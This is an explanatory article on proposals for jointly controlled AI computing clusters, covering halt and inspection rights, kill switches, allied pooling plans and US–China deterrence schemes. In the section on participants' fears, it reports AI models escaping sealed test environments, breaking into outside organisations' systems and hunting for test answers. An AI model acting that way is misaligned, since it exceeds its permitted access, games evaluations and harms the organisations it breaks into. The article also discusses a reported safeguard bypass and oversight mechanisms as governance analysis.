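# Jointly Controlled Computing Clusters for International AI Projects

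## What a jointly controlled AI cluster is and why it has been proposed

A jointly controlled AI cluster is a large installation of AI chips that two or more states control together, so that no state decides alone what the chips do. Some proposals would have allied countries pool their chips to build a model that none of them could build alone. Others would give rival powers the means to disable each other's chips. As of December 2026, no such cluster appears to be in operation, and the idea exists mainly in policy papers.

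### Compute, training and weights

Developers build AI models from data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Compute comes from specialised chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for drawing images and later found well suited to AI. A cluster is a large number of these chips working as one system. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses the word even when the chips are in different places, though developers usually put them in one big data centre because communication between distant machines is less efficient. This practice may be changing. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey) points to distributed training, a set of techniques that lets data centres in different countries work on the same job. Nobody has yet shown the newest of these techniques working at the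 scale of the largest models.

A model starts as a network with a vast number of adjustable values, called weights. During a training run, the cluster feeds data through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for weeks or months. Engineers count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, and training uses more of them than any other stage of development. The result is a file of weights. Anyone with a usable copy can run the model on other machines, and on far fewer of them than training required. Clusters also run models for customers and test them. Any of these jobs, including training, is called a workload.

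The main reason for trying to control chips is that they are physical objects whose owners can restrict access to them, while data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and pass on. Sastry and colleagues add that big AI projects are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, that compute is easy to measure, and that only a few firms dominate key steps in making the chips. In 2024 they included a joint international AI project and "multiparty control" over risky training runs among the policies they thought worth exploring, although the co-authors disagreed about which of their ideas, if any, would be desirable.

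They also acknowledged that better algorithms and hardware reduce the compute required for a given ability, and that a small, specialised model may be dangerous without ever needing a large cluster. Joint control of a cluster therefore covers only large workloads, and its value depends on how much those workloads continue to matter. It also becomes much less effective once a copy of the model's weights has left the facility.

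### Permitting, halting and observing

"Joint control" can mean at least three different powers: to permit work, to halt it, and to observe it. These powers can exist separately, though people often speak as if they always came together.

Suppose three states, A, B and C, pay for one data centre on A's territory. A is the host state, and together they hire a company, the operator, to run the machines from day to day. All three states are participants, and each has whatever rights the founding agreement gives it.

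Suppose B's only power is to approve or refuse each training run before the operator starts it. B can then block a project it dislikes, but it has no role after approving a run. If the operator swaps in a different dataset in the second week, B will not find out, and could not stop the run if it did.

C has only a stop right, which is the power to halt the machines at any time. It receives no reports, so it must decide when to use that power based on rumour, its own intelligence services or whatever A chooses to tell it. The right is also weak if restarting doesn't require C's approval, because the operator can resume the job the next morning and C has to halt it again.

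If the agreement instead allows B only to observe, its inspectors can read the logs and see which job is running on which chips. They may discover that the operator is training the kind of model that A promised not to build. B can then protest, withdraw its money or warn other governments, but it cannot stop the run directly. Observation is therefore only as useful as the pressure B can apply outside the data centre.

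A right to permit work also serves as a right to halt it when the permission expires. If B's approval lasts seven days and the operator must renew it, B can stop the work by not answering, with a delay of up to a week. But if the participants quarrel or lose contact, the machines stop under an expiring permission, while under a stop right they keep running until somebody acts. A state that fears runaway training will prefer the expiring permission, and a state that has spent billions on a half-finished run will probably prefer the stop right.

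None of these powers entitles a participant to what the cluster produces. B could hold all three and still have no right to use the model or receive a copy of its weights. C's universities could also have free use of a third of the chips while C has no say over what A does with the rest. Both arrangements are called "sharing compute", so they are easy to confuse.

### What the participants are afraid of

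One fear is that the host state, A, could let its partners, B and C, pay for most of a training run and then send in the police to seize the weights. The partners' right to stop the run protects them only if they use it before A has a copy worth keeping. A may have one before training ends, because developers save partly trained versions along the way.

Another risk is that a partner secretly trains something dangerous. C might book its share of machine time for a medical model and use the time to build a tool for attacking power grids. The power to observe is the natural remedy on the shared machines, but it doesn't cover data centres that C owns elsewhere.

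AI can also cause harm when no one acts in bad faith. In July 2026, as Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey recount, OpenAI lost control of some of its models while measuring how well they could hack. The models escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic then reviewed its own cyber tests and found three cases in which its models had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed and had broken into the systems of outside organisations. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey conclude that a country that only buys access to such models has no say in how developers train and contain them, and that a share in a joint project would give it one. They concede that a partnership of states would have more room to be cautious but would not be so by default.

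The remaining fear is that a foreign supplier cuts off access. This one has already come true, if only for a few weeks.

### The access order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, gave several European organisations access to Claude Mythos 5. According to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, they included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Mythos 5 was unusually good at finding software flaws, an ability that can help attackers break in or defenders repair the flaws first.

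Ten days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order, which cited national security authorities, applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, including Americans.

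The government's reasons for the order are still partly unclear. Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specifics, but that it believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration and considered it trivial, because the technique found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. This account comes from the company that received the order. Outsiders could not compare it with the government's version because the order was not yet public when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* was published.

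Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions in stages. In late June, he allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. He then withdrew the controls altogether in a notice, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, stating that exporting the models no longer required a licence. According to DW, Anthropic announced the news late on 30 June and said that Fable 5 would be available worldwide again the next day.

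The European users had none of the three powers. Their arrangement was with a company that answered to a government they had no vote in. In *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, Manthorpe described a "major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States, who began pressing their own governments to act.

The episode only partly supports the case for joint clusters, however. Washington cut off access to a finished model but did not restrict anyone's chips. The right to stop a shared data centre would not have restored NATO's access. The partners would have needed a comparable model of their own and a guaranteed right to use it. The order also applied to the company's foreign staff. If state A issued a similar order to the operator of the shared data centre, it could presumably lock out the engineers from states B and C, whatever the founding agreement promised them.

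The right to stop a project creates a further problem, because it also lets one participant cut off the others. Suppose B joins to avoid depending on a single foreign party that can cut off its access, and the agreement lets any participant halt the work. B then depends on both A and C not to halt it, though gaining the same right and a voice in the project may well make this worthwhile.

### Who has the compute

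The distribution of chips explains why the loss of one supplier worried so many countries. On 24 November 2025, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, gave these approximate shares of the world's AI compute:

| Holder | Share of global AI compute, November 2025 |
|---|---|
| United States | 75% |
| China | 15% |
| European Union | 5% |
| All others (the remainder) | 5% |

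The figures are a year old, and companies have built a great deal since. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, writing after the summer of 2026, put Europe's operational AI compute at roughly a tenth of the American total and expected a substantial gap to last through 2030. Their estimate is higher than the older one of a fifteenth, but the two don't show a trend because the newer one covers all of Europe and the older one only the European Union.

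According to Abecassis and colleagues, mid-sized economies face a choice between dependency and weakness. Adopting American or Chinese AI systems exposes them to data theft, withheld capabilities and interrupted service, while holding back risks leaving them behind economically and militarily. The paper proposes that these countries pool their resources. Abecassis and colleagues think that existing, planned and readily attainable compute would probably be enough to produce frontier models, the most capable of their time, within a few years, though keeping up after that would take significantly more investment. By their count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

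The researchers are perhaps the stronger half of that argument, because pooling chips changes who directs them without adding any. On the 2025 figures, if every country outside the United States and China contributed all its chips, the pool would hold about 10% of the world's compute, less than a seventh of the American share. That might be enough to build a respectable model, but it would give the members no control over training elsewhere. A joint cluster meant to restrain the most advanced training, rather than catch up with it, would need to include the United States and China, because together they had 90% of the compute.

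### Where governments stood in December 2026

Governments issued three notable appeals on AI safety in November 2026. Each touches on one of the powers that shared control of compute would involve, but none proposes such control, at least as published or reported.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security was released on 9 November. Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Two weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron of France said 18 heads of state and government supported it, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The developers who signed promised to set up mechanisms for interrupting their models, according to ABC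 Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Only the developer could use these mechanisms to halt its models; no foreign government could trigger them. The declaration is also non-binding, as Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* pointed out.

On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The oversight would cover advanced models, but nothing in the reported plan would let one state inspect the workloads in another's data centre. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said yes when asked whether her country should have an off-button to cut access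 to a developer's models in an emergency, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*. Such a button would disconnect Barbados but leave the cluster running.

The summit also produced the one proposal that involves sharing hardware. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that participants wanted governments, businesses and philanthropies to set up regional pools of GPUs, so that every country could have a basic level of computing power. The pools would be shared to give countries access, as when C's universities use a third of the chips. Xinhua mentioned no right for members to halt or inspect one another's work.

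A week later, on 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham of the United Kingdom called for a "Manchester Compact", which he wants the G20 group of large economies to sign at a summit in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The government's release, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, lists four guardrails. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve good ends and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The fourth guardrail, which comes closest to a power over running machines, is that people should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong "and step in". The release does not specify whether the developer, its home government or a foreign government would do so.

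## Proposals among allies who pool their computing power

The most concrete plan for a cluster that allies would control jointly is "Intelsat for AGI", from the philosopher William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. Intelsat was the international organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) had already recommended it as a model for AGI, which would probably have more commercial uses than military or scientific ones.

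MacAskill describes the note as work in progress, expects many of its details to be wrong, and does not currently plan to continue the research. The details are still worth reviewing because allies would have to settle most of them before sharing a data centre.

### Nine founders and one majority owner

Nine countries would found the organisation. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because chip-making depends on their companies. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, which chip-making also depends on, to make it easier for China to take part. He would invite China as an ordinary member because he assumes the United States would not accept it as a founder.

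Each founder would pay in proportion to its shares. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders 15% between them. The organisation would sell another 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. It would reserve the last 10% for countries "in good standing", meaning those that refrain from unauthorised frontier training and from attacking members. Countries would vote according to their shares, while companies and individuals would receive profits but no votes.

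The United States could therefore settle most questions alone, but some major decisions would need wider consent. In MacAskill's draft treaty, these include choosing the company that builds the models and deciding when to deploy them. They do not include starting or stopping a training run, so the United States could apparently do either alone. The imbalance is deliberate. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that giving the allies a few meaningful rights would bring most of the benefits of an international project, and that day-to-day American control would make it more feasible and less bureaucratic.

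The organisation would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would ban frontier training anywhere else. The draft treaty is looser and would let a member use more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model if the organisation approved and could verify that the model was not learning to automate AI research in any meaningful way. The organisation could also change the limit as algorithms improve. Countries that stayed outside but respected the limit would get a share of the profits and restricted access to the models. MacAskill would exclude all other non-members from AI-related trade.

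### Kill switches without a rule for using them

MacAskill proposes placing half of the project's compute in the United States and half in other founding countries. The data centres would have kill switches "which leadership from all founding members have access to". The switches are mainly meant to prevent the United States from taking full control of the data centres once the project has produced AGI. For the same reason, he would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders.

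MacAskill does not specify whether one founder may use the switches alone. If so, New Zealand could halt a training run for which the United States had paid more than half the cost. If all nine must agree, the switches would be useless in the case they are meant for, because the United States would have to consent to being stopped. A threshold rule, such as letting any three founders act together, would avoid both problems. MacAskill proposes such a rule for the encrypted weights, which two-thirds of the founders could unlock, but not for the switches.

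It is also unclear whether a switch would pause the chips or ruin them, whether it would reach every data centre or only the American ones, and who would have the authority to turn the machines back on after a halt. The draft treaty repeats the rule about placing half the compute in the United States but has no clause on kill switches, so an ally that signed it as it stands would have no right to use one.

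In a footnote to *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a copy of the note on a discussion forum, MacAskill also writes that "plausibly, the US wouldn't stand for this." He offers a milder variant there, which he credits to the researcher Lukas Finnveden. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of the project's chips and could destroy its own chips at any time if it thought others were breaking the agreement.

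This variant does make clear that each owner may act alone. It also discourages rash use, because a government that panics loses its own investment. But it protects the allies much less. MacAskill does not set the fractions. If they followed the founders' investments, the eight allies would own 15 of every 67 chips, or about 22%, and the United States could carry on with the other 78%. Destroying chips would also not retrieve any weights that the Americans had already copied. And since the damage is permanent, no founder could use this power to pause the work for a month while researchers investigated an alarming test result.

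### A partnership that Washington runs

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed an earlier plan for a partnership between the US government, allied democracies and the leading Western AI and chip companies. The plan would give the allies no switch. Its closest model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies shared the costs of a project that the United States led.

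The partnership would grow in five phases:

1. The governments and companies agree on a pilot project and commit themselves to buying the next generation of AI chips before it exists.
2. They use those chips to build one cluster and train one frontier model, with risk assessments and tests throughout. Participating countries then use the model over the network, or licensed bodies in each country receive the weights.
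3. If the pilot succeeds, they buy the following generation of chips and build a larger cluster. Belfield expects a decision of this kind every one to two years.
4. Chip makers sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. Private and national frontier projects join because they can no longer get the hardware, without any law against their training runs.
5. The partnership makes agreements with adversaries, above all China, and may become the main place where they can check what the West is building. They would not become members, because Belfield considers the risk of espionage too high.

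Building up in steps has an advantage over Forethought's plan, because no country has to risk its whole contribution on an organisation that has never trained anything. It also gives the allies regular chances to leave, which is nearly all the power they would have. Belfield considers decisions by consensus, by one vote per state and by votes weighted by contribution. He thinks all of them risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted. He expects the US government to make the decisions after notifying or consulting its partners, who could object and "could always withdraw participation".

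The value of that right depends on what a country contributed. The clusters would be in the United States, guarded by US security agencies, so a partner that had contributed only cash could refuse to pay for the next cluster but could not stop the present one. The Netherlands and Taiwan would be in a stronger position because the project could not easily replace chip-making equipment from the Dutch company ASML or the factories of Taiwan's TSMC, though withholding these would weaken the project only slowly.

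Belfield describes a start permission for a different institution, his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, a treaty against the spread of advanced chips. The chips for a training run would work only after all parties had approved the workload cryptographically, which would make stolen chips useless. He compares this to handing out vetoes, but he does not give the allies such a veto over the partnership's own cluster. Nobody could have installed one anyway. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists his paper among several international proposals that depend on technical mechanisms, including enforcement through hardware, that do not yet exist at the standard governments would need. Forethought's kill switches presumably have the same problem.

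The allies would at least know more than they do now. Belfield expects a joint project would have to tell its members when a training run was due, how long it would last, and how much compute and which data it would use. But he is predicting how partners would behave, and does not propose a right to inspect the machines.

### Pools without the United States

Abecassis and colleagues worry about dependency and weakness, and their "bridge powers" blueprint proposes a computing pool that neither Washington nor Beijing controls. Members would contribute money, compute, data or staff, and receive access and licensing rights in proportion to their contributions. The machines would be housed at a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member states. Appointed managers would run the project with considerable freedom under the members' oversight, because slow consensus had hampered earlier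 international ventures.

The blueprint's cost estimates are fairly modest. Abecassis and colleagues projected that a leading training run would cost $6.6 billion in 2028, compared with about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the cluster for it would cost $20.6 billion, compared with about $3 billion. For hardware, they rely partly on five planned European "gigafactories", each due to have more than 100,000 AI chips by 2027. They also hope that better methods will make up for lower spending.

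Abecassis and colleagues propose no right to halt the work, no right to inspect workloads and no penalty for a member that breaks the agreement. They do want to minimise the use of machines in non-member countries or under foreign ownership, since a foreign provider could tamper with a model or cut off access. But France or Germany, as host to one of the core facilities, would have the same physical control over the other members' work and could do the same.

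Anton Leicht, of the Carnegie Endowment think tank, thinks a serious attempt would cost far more. In *The Moonshot*, written just after the American order against Fable 5 in June, Leicht (2026) estimates about $500 billion over four years, most of it from national treasuries. Between $275 billion and $300 billion would buy about three million advanced chips and the data centres to house them. Staff would cost $65 billion, at salaries to match those of American laboratories. Another $80 billion would go to electricity subsidies, payments to host regions and other measures to keep voters' support, which he calls "a package of bribes". He admits that his hardware figures could be far off, and expects only the order of magnitude to be right.

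The two plans differ on what a project would achieve if it never reached the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues believe it would still bring home researchers, build up data and infrastructure, and strengthen its members' bargaining position. Leicht thinks it would mostly have wasted the money. He argues that a project some months behind has little to copy if the United States keeps its best models secret, and that importing those models is cheaper if the United States sells them freely. His argument is persuasive for a country that only wants to match American military or economic power, but less so for a hospital system or a tax office, which may need a dependable model more than the best one. Leicht concedes that second-rank models have such uses.

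Of these proposals, Leicht's deals most thoroughly with the risk that partners will leave. He would start with the European Union, Canada and Australia, and keep places open for Britain, Japan and South Korea, which he considers too dependent on the United States to be reliable at first. Members would irrevocably commit most of their money, talent and infrastructure, and could not sell their shares early. Each government would appoint a "project czar", a senior political figure who would present its demands to the project and report the project's needs back to it.

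None of the czars could stop a training run, and Leicht wants the government side kept entirely separate from the technical work so that government does not slow the work down. His safeguards hold the coalition together when a member becomes reluctant to continue. If the member is reluctant for a good reason, because the project is training something dangerous, it can only complain or leave and forfeit its investment.

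Leicht worries most about the United States, which would not be a member but could block exports of the American-designed chips the project would need. He proposes a "coercion shield", under which the coalition would respond by withholding the chip-making machines and materials that American companies need. He calls this highly risky, and ends by predicting that no government will attempt any of it.

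### A single facility for the world

Proposals to concentrate dangerous training in one place are older than these plans. In October 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis published *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, which proposed an organisation that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. It was not purely a plan for allies, since the United States and China could both champion it. *Taking control* (2023) combined the same consortium with a global cap on compute, so that its researchers could work without being in a race.

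Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for training runs outside the joint project. OpenAI's GPT-4, a leading model at the time, had used about twenty times as much, according to Belfield's figures. Forethought's limit is 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher than Hausenloy's. Governments would order cloud companies to block larger runs, verify each other's enforcement, and withhold chips and chip-making equipment from any signatory that cheated.

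MAGIC has the clearest safety reason for halting work. Its staff would monitor models throughout training and abort a run at signs of dangerous abilities. If they could not prove a design safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The consortium as a whole would hold this power, and the proposal gives member states no separate right to use it. Member states might also see little of the work, because the facility would be cut off from the internet, on neutral ground such as Singapore, and would vet its research before sharing it even with their scientists. Hausenloy and colleagues expected the members to fund it together but did not say how to split the cost, and they set aside whether governments would agree to the ban.

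### Buying shares instead of signing a treaty

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that governments need to found a new institution. He would leave development to one or more companies, probably American, and encourage people and governments worldwide to buy their shares. Any one country might own up to 20%, for example. Private investors could supply most of the capital. Foreign governments would vote as shareholders and regulate the products sold in their own countries, but the host government would keep the power to shut down development on safety grounds.

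Bostrom describes an optional kill switch controlled by foreign states, and does so more precisely than MacAskill. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and use it to send signed messages to the American data centres at regular intervals. The machines would run only while enough messages arrived. The participants could set the threshold so that no country could stop the work alone but any two-thirds of them could. With nine countries, the machines would need at least four messages, so they would stop if six countries sent none. This is an expiring permission, but its purpose is narrower than accident prevention. The countries would use it to make the United States respect their rights as investors.

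Bostrom's main argument is that American law gives allies stronger protection for property they own than for promises made to them. During the Second World War, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would continue full cooperation on atomic energy after victory unless both decided to stop. In 1946, with the bomb built, Congress passed a law that cut Britain off. Congress can override even a ratified treaty by statute, and the other country then has no remedy in American courts. But the Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, including property owned by foreigners.

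This is a serious objection to any treaty for a cluster on American soil. Bostrom also acknowledges that the United States has frozen or seized foreign-owned assets under emergency laws, though often with later review or compensation. Compensation would not restore access to AI for a government that had invested to secure it. The order of June 2026 did not take anyone's shares, but a foreign shareholder in Anthropic would have lost access like any other foreign user.

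### What each plan would give its participants

In the table, "unspecified" means that the proposal does not address the point.

| Plan | Who pays | Who may halt work | Who may observe it | If a partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Members, in proportion to shares; US 52% | Founders' leaders have kill switches; unspecified whether one may act alone | Unspecified inside the project; overseers check approved large runs outside it | Kill switches and divided weights |
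| Own-chips variant | Unspecified; presumably each founder buys its chips | Each founder, for its own chips only | Unspecified | A founder destroys its own chips |
| US-led allied partnership | Governments, companies and investors | The US government, in effect | Allies receive some information about each run | Allies may withdraw; unspecified if the US defects |
| Bridge powers partnership | Members, in money or in kind | Unspecified | General oversight; no stated right to inspect workloads | Unspecified |
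| Leicht's middle-power project | Mostly national treasuries, about $500 billion | No right for individual members | Czars and their teams, as liaisons | A member that leaves forfeits what it committed |
| MAGIC | Members together; shares unspecified | The consortium | Staff inside; members check each other's enforcement of the ban | Export controls |
| Open global investment | Mainly private investors, with governments free to buy shares | The host government; optionally a set number of foreign states | The host government; shareholders through company governance | Lawsuits, seizure of local data centres, optional kill switch |

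Of the proposals listed, only the own-chips variant clearly lets one ally act alone, and it does so by limiting what that ally can do. The proposals provide even less for observation. A founding member of Intelsat for AGI might have access to a switch but no reliable way of learning when to use it.

### The case for pooling

The most obvious reason for allies to pool computing power is to share the cost. Belfield estimated that a cluster for a 10²⁹ FLOP training run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, enough that even the largest companies would be risking their survival. Several governments could spread the debt. This is a stronger reason for Canada or France, which could not pay alone, than for the United States. In Forethought's plan, the eight partners of the United States would together contribute only 15% of the capital, so the United States would be joining more for their engineers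 and their place in the chip supply chain than for their money.

The more interesting reason is safety. A developer with a long lead has time to stop and test a worrying model, whereas one with a rival close behind would lose the race by stopping. Forethought thinks even a pause of a few months could be very valuable when AI begins to improve itself quickly. MacAskill accepts that larger training runs would bring that point sooner, but he thinks the trade is worthwhile, partly because he expects AI systems to do much of the safety research once they are good enough, so extra time then would be worth more than extra time earlier.

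A partnership can gain this kind of lead only with the United States and its chips. Without them, it would be one more competitor close behind the leaders, and might even shorten the leaders' pauses. The partnership would also need a way to slow everyone else down. As Bostrom points out, a joint project does not by itself stop companies or other countries from running their own, and he sees little sign that governments would agree to a ban.

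Pooling might also restrain the strongest member. Forethought argues that each country in a coalition of democracies would fear being overpowered by the others and would insist on safeguards. Belfield adds that a president would find it harder to plan a surprise attack with advanced AI if allied governments and companies had to cooperate. He ranks a private, a national and an allied project on seven qualities, placing the allied one first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding rivalry, keeping the peace and resisting misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgement, and the high ones for restraint are hard to reconcile with a partnership in which the allies have no vote.

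### The case against

Involving more governments adds bureaucracy, which MacAskill fears could let competitors overtake the project or lead to blunders that end with AI systems taking control. The F-35 programme, which Belfield uses as a model, does not ease this concern, because it became notorious for delays and cost overruns.

Each additional member also adds a way for secrets to leak. The usual example is Klaus Fuchs, the German-born British physicist who passed Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union. But Belfield notes that several of the other atomic spies were American, and that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with close allies. One contributor to an online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggested requiring member governments to provide state-level security for the developers in their countries, and giving the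 founders only encrypted pieces of the weights. The same contributor noted that members would have less reason to build rival models, which somebody might steal or release. That may leave fewer targets for theft, but it makes the remaining one much more valuable.

The hardest objection is that a joint project could concentrate power. Belfield calculates that his partnership could reduce the number of Western frontier projects from perhaps four to one. MacAskill lists concentration and abuse of power, along with reduced innovation, as drawbacks of an international project compared with regulated private companies. A monopoly would give the project time to be careful, but it would also make the project worth capturing, and if the allies' safeguards failed, they would have helped fund the abuse of power they feared.

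In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, MacAskill still tentatively considers an international project the best of the feasible options, but he has grown more hesitant since he first wrote the note. He now thinks it more likely that AI's improvements to its own software will be relatively muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make their systems do what people intend. Either would make a long lead less necessary, but would do little to reassure a country that fears losing access to American models. His doubts therefore weaken the safety case for pooling computing power more than they weaken the allies' own reasons for wanting it.

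## Proposals between rivals who can disable each other's computing power

Allies who share a cluster worry mainly that a partner will take more than its share. But the United States and China would each expect the other to cheat, so plans for an arrangement between them depend on threats. Each side could ruin the other's chips, and would keep its promises for fear of losing its own chips.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

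*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares the rivalry between AI powers to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. If one state seemed about to build it and dominate everyone else, its rivals would have good reason to wreck the project first. They might begin by quietly corrupting a training run, then disrupt the supply of chips or electricity, and finally fire missiles at the data centre. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Its proponents believe that MAIM already applies to the AI powers, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

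Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) does not require a treaty, though it would be safer with one. In its more developed form, states would deliberately leave their AI facilities exposed, announce how they would respond to particular acts, and perhaps install jointly controlled off-switches. A rival could use such a switch to halt an alarming project without killing anyone. Both sides could then develop AI at a similar, regulated pace.

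Until rival states agreed on inspections, they would have to rely on spying. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is harder to put into practice than its proponents acknowledge. A missile launch is visible from space, but a dangerous training run looks much like any other use of a data centre. A state might therefore miss the project it feared or attack a harmless one.

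### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, released by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, proposes a formal deal based on each side's ability to disable the other's computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heads the group. The plan is written as a fictional history of the years to 2040, but the group means it as a recommendation and doesn't expect events to follow it. In the story, the United States and China reach their deal in 2029, shortly before AI systems could have fully automated AI research, and they delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the group gives something like this a 5–20% chance of happening.

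The two governments would begin by finding the chips. New chips are easy to track because few companies make them. Most existing ones are in very large data centres, and many of the rest can be traced through sales records. The group estimates that this would locate 98.5% of them, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on Astral Codex Ten by Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the plan. The chips would then go to licensed data centres, where each government could send auditors to check the other's work. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the monitoring hardware would initially cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre.

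AI companies would also have to publish their research, including their training code and algorithms, though they could keep their model weights secret. Outside experts could then spot unsafe methods, and other companies and countries could catch up. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others watched, without a global regulator.

Publication would also help anyone running a secret project on hidden chips. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A* (2026), by one of the plan's authors, estimates that such a project could use about 38% of all AI progress under full publication, against 7% if researchers worked in almost complete isolation. It puts the risk of a secret project overtaking the deal at around 20%, but still favors wide scrutiny because it should produce better safety rules.

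Surprisingly, the plan has the world keep building data centres throughout the slowdown. Extra compute would let developers choose safer but less efficient methods, and governments can guard chips more easily than ideas. But the extra chips would make a renewed race much faster if the deal failed.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) calculates how much faster an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly design better AI systems, would run if it happened later, when the world has more compute. The AI Futures Project expects the world's compute to grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. It also estimates that each tenfold increase would make an explosion about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases, so an explosion in 2033 would run 25 times as fast as one in 2030, and one in 2040 would run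 about 600 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

### If one side breaks the deal

The authors take this danger seriously because they don't expect the deal to be very durable. One of them estimates a 50% chance that it would collapse or seriously weaken within ten years. They therefore want the new compute to be easy to destroy, an arrangement they call "mutually assured compute destruction".

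The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. Neither could defend its machines from the neighbouring rival. In Forethought's account, the American chips would also need encrypted "continue" messages from China, and the Chinese chips would need them from the United States. These messages are expiring permissions like those in Bostrom's plan, except that a single rival could stop the machines by withholding them. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the two countries could use the kill switches and the foreign sites together or separately. Using both makes sense because an owner might secretly disable a shutdown mechanism on its own chips but could not secretly move a data centre out of Mongolia.

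Suppose the United States broke the deal by secretly using its data centres to automate AI research. If everything worked, events would run roughly like this:

1. China detects the breach through its auditors or the monitoring equipment.
2. It stops sending "continue" messages, and the American chips in Mongolia shut down.
3. It moves to seize or destroy the data centres. The Americans cannot hold them, so they wreck the machines as they leave.
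4. The United States cuts off China's chips in Canada, and China wrecks those machines in the same way.
5. Each side also destroys the other's new chip factories and robots, which the plan confines to exposed economic zones. Otherwise the defector could quickly rebuild.
6. Both return to the chips they had put in "cold storage" under the deal, in amounts that reflect the balance of power before it.

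The proposal places data centres close to the rival because distant ones were thought more likely to start a war. An owner might be able to defend a distant data centre, or the rival might choose not to attack it. If the owner has no chance of defending a site from the beginning, it can destroy its own machines, so the rival doesn't have to bomb them.

This would not restore the old balance completely. In Forethought's figures for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's working compute, China 20% and everyone else 45%. The cold stores are split 80%, 8% and 12%, in the same order. After mutual destruction, the United States would therefore have ten times as much compute as China, up from 1.75 times. But China would keep everything it had learned from years of published research, and most likely the advances in chip-making too. Forethought fears that this could leave China able to dominate,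 especially if the deal collapsed and neither side destroyed anything.

### Where the threat could fail

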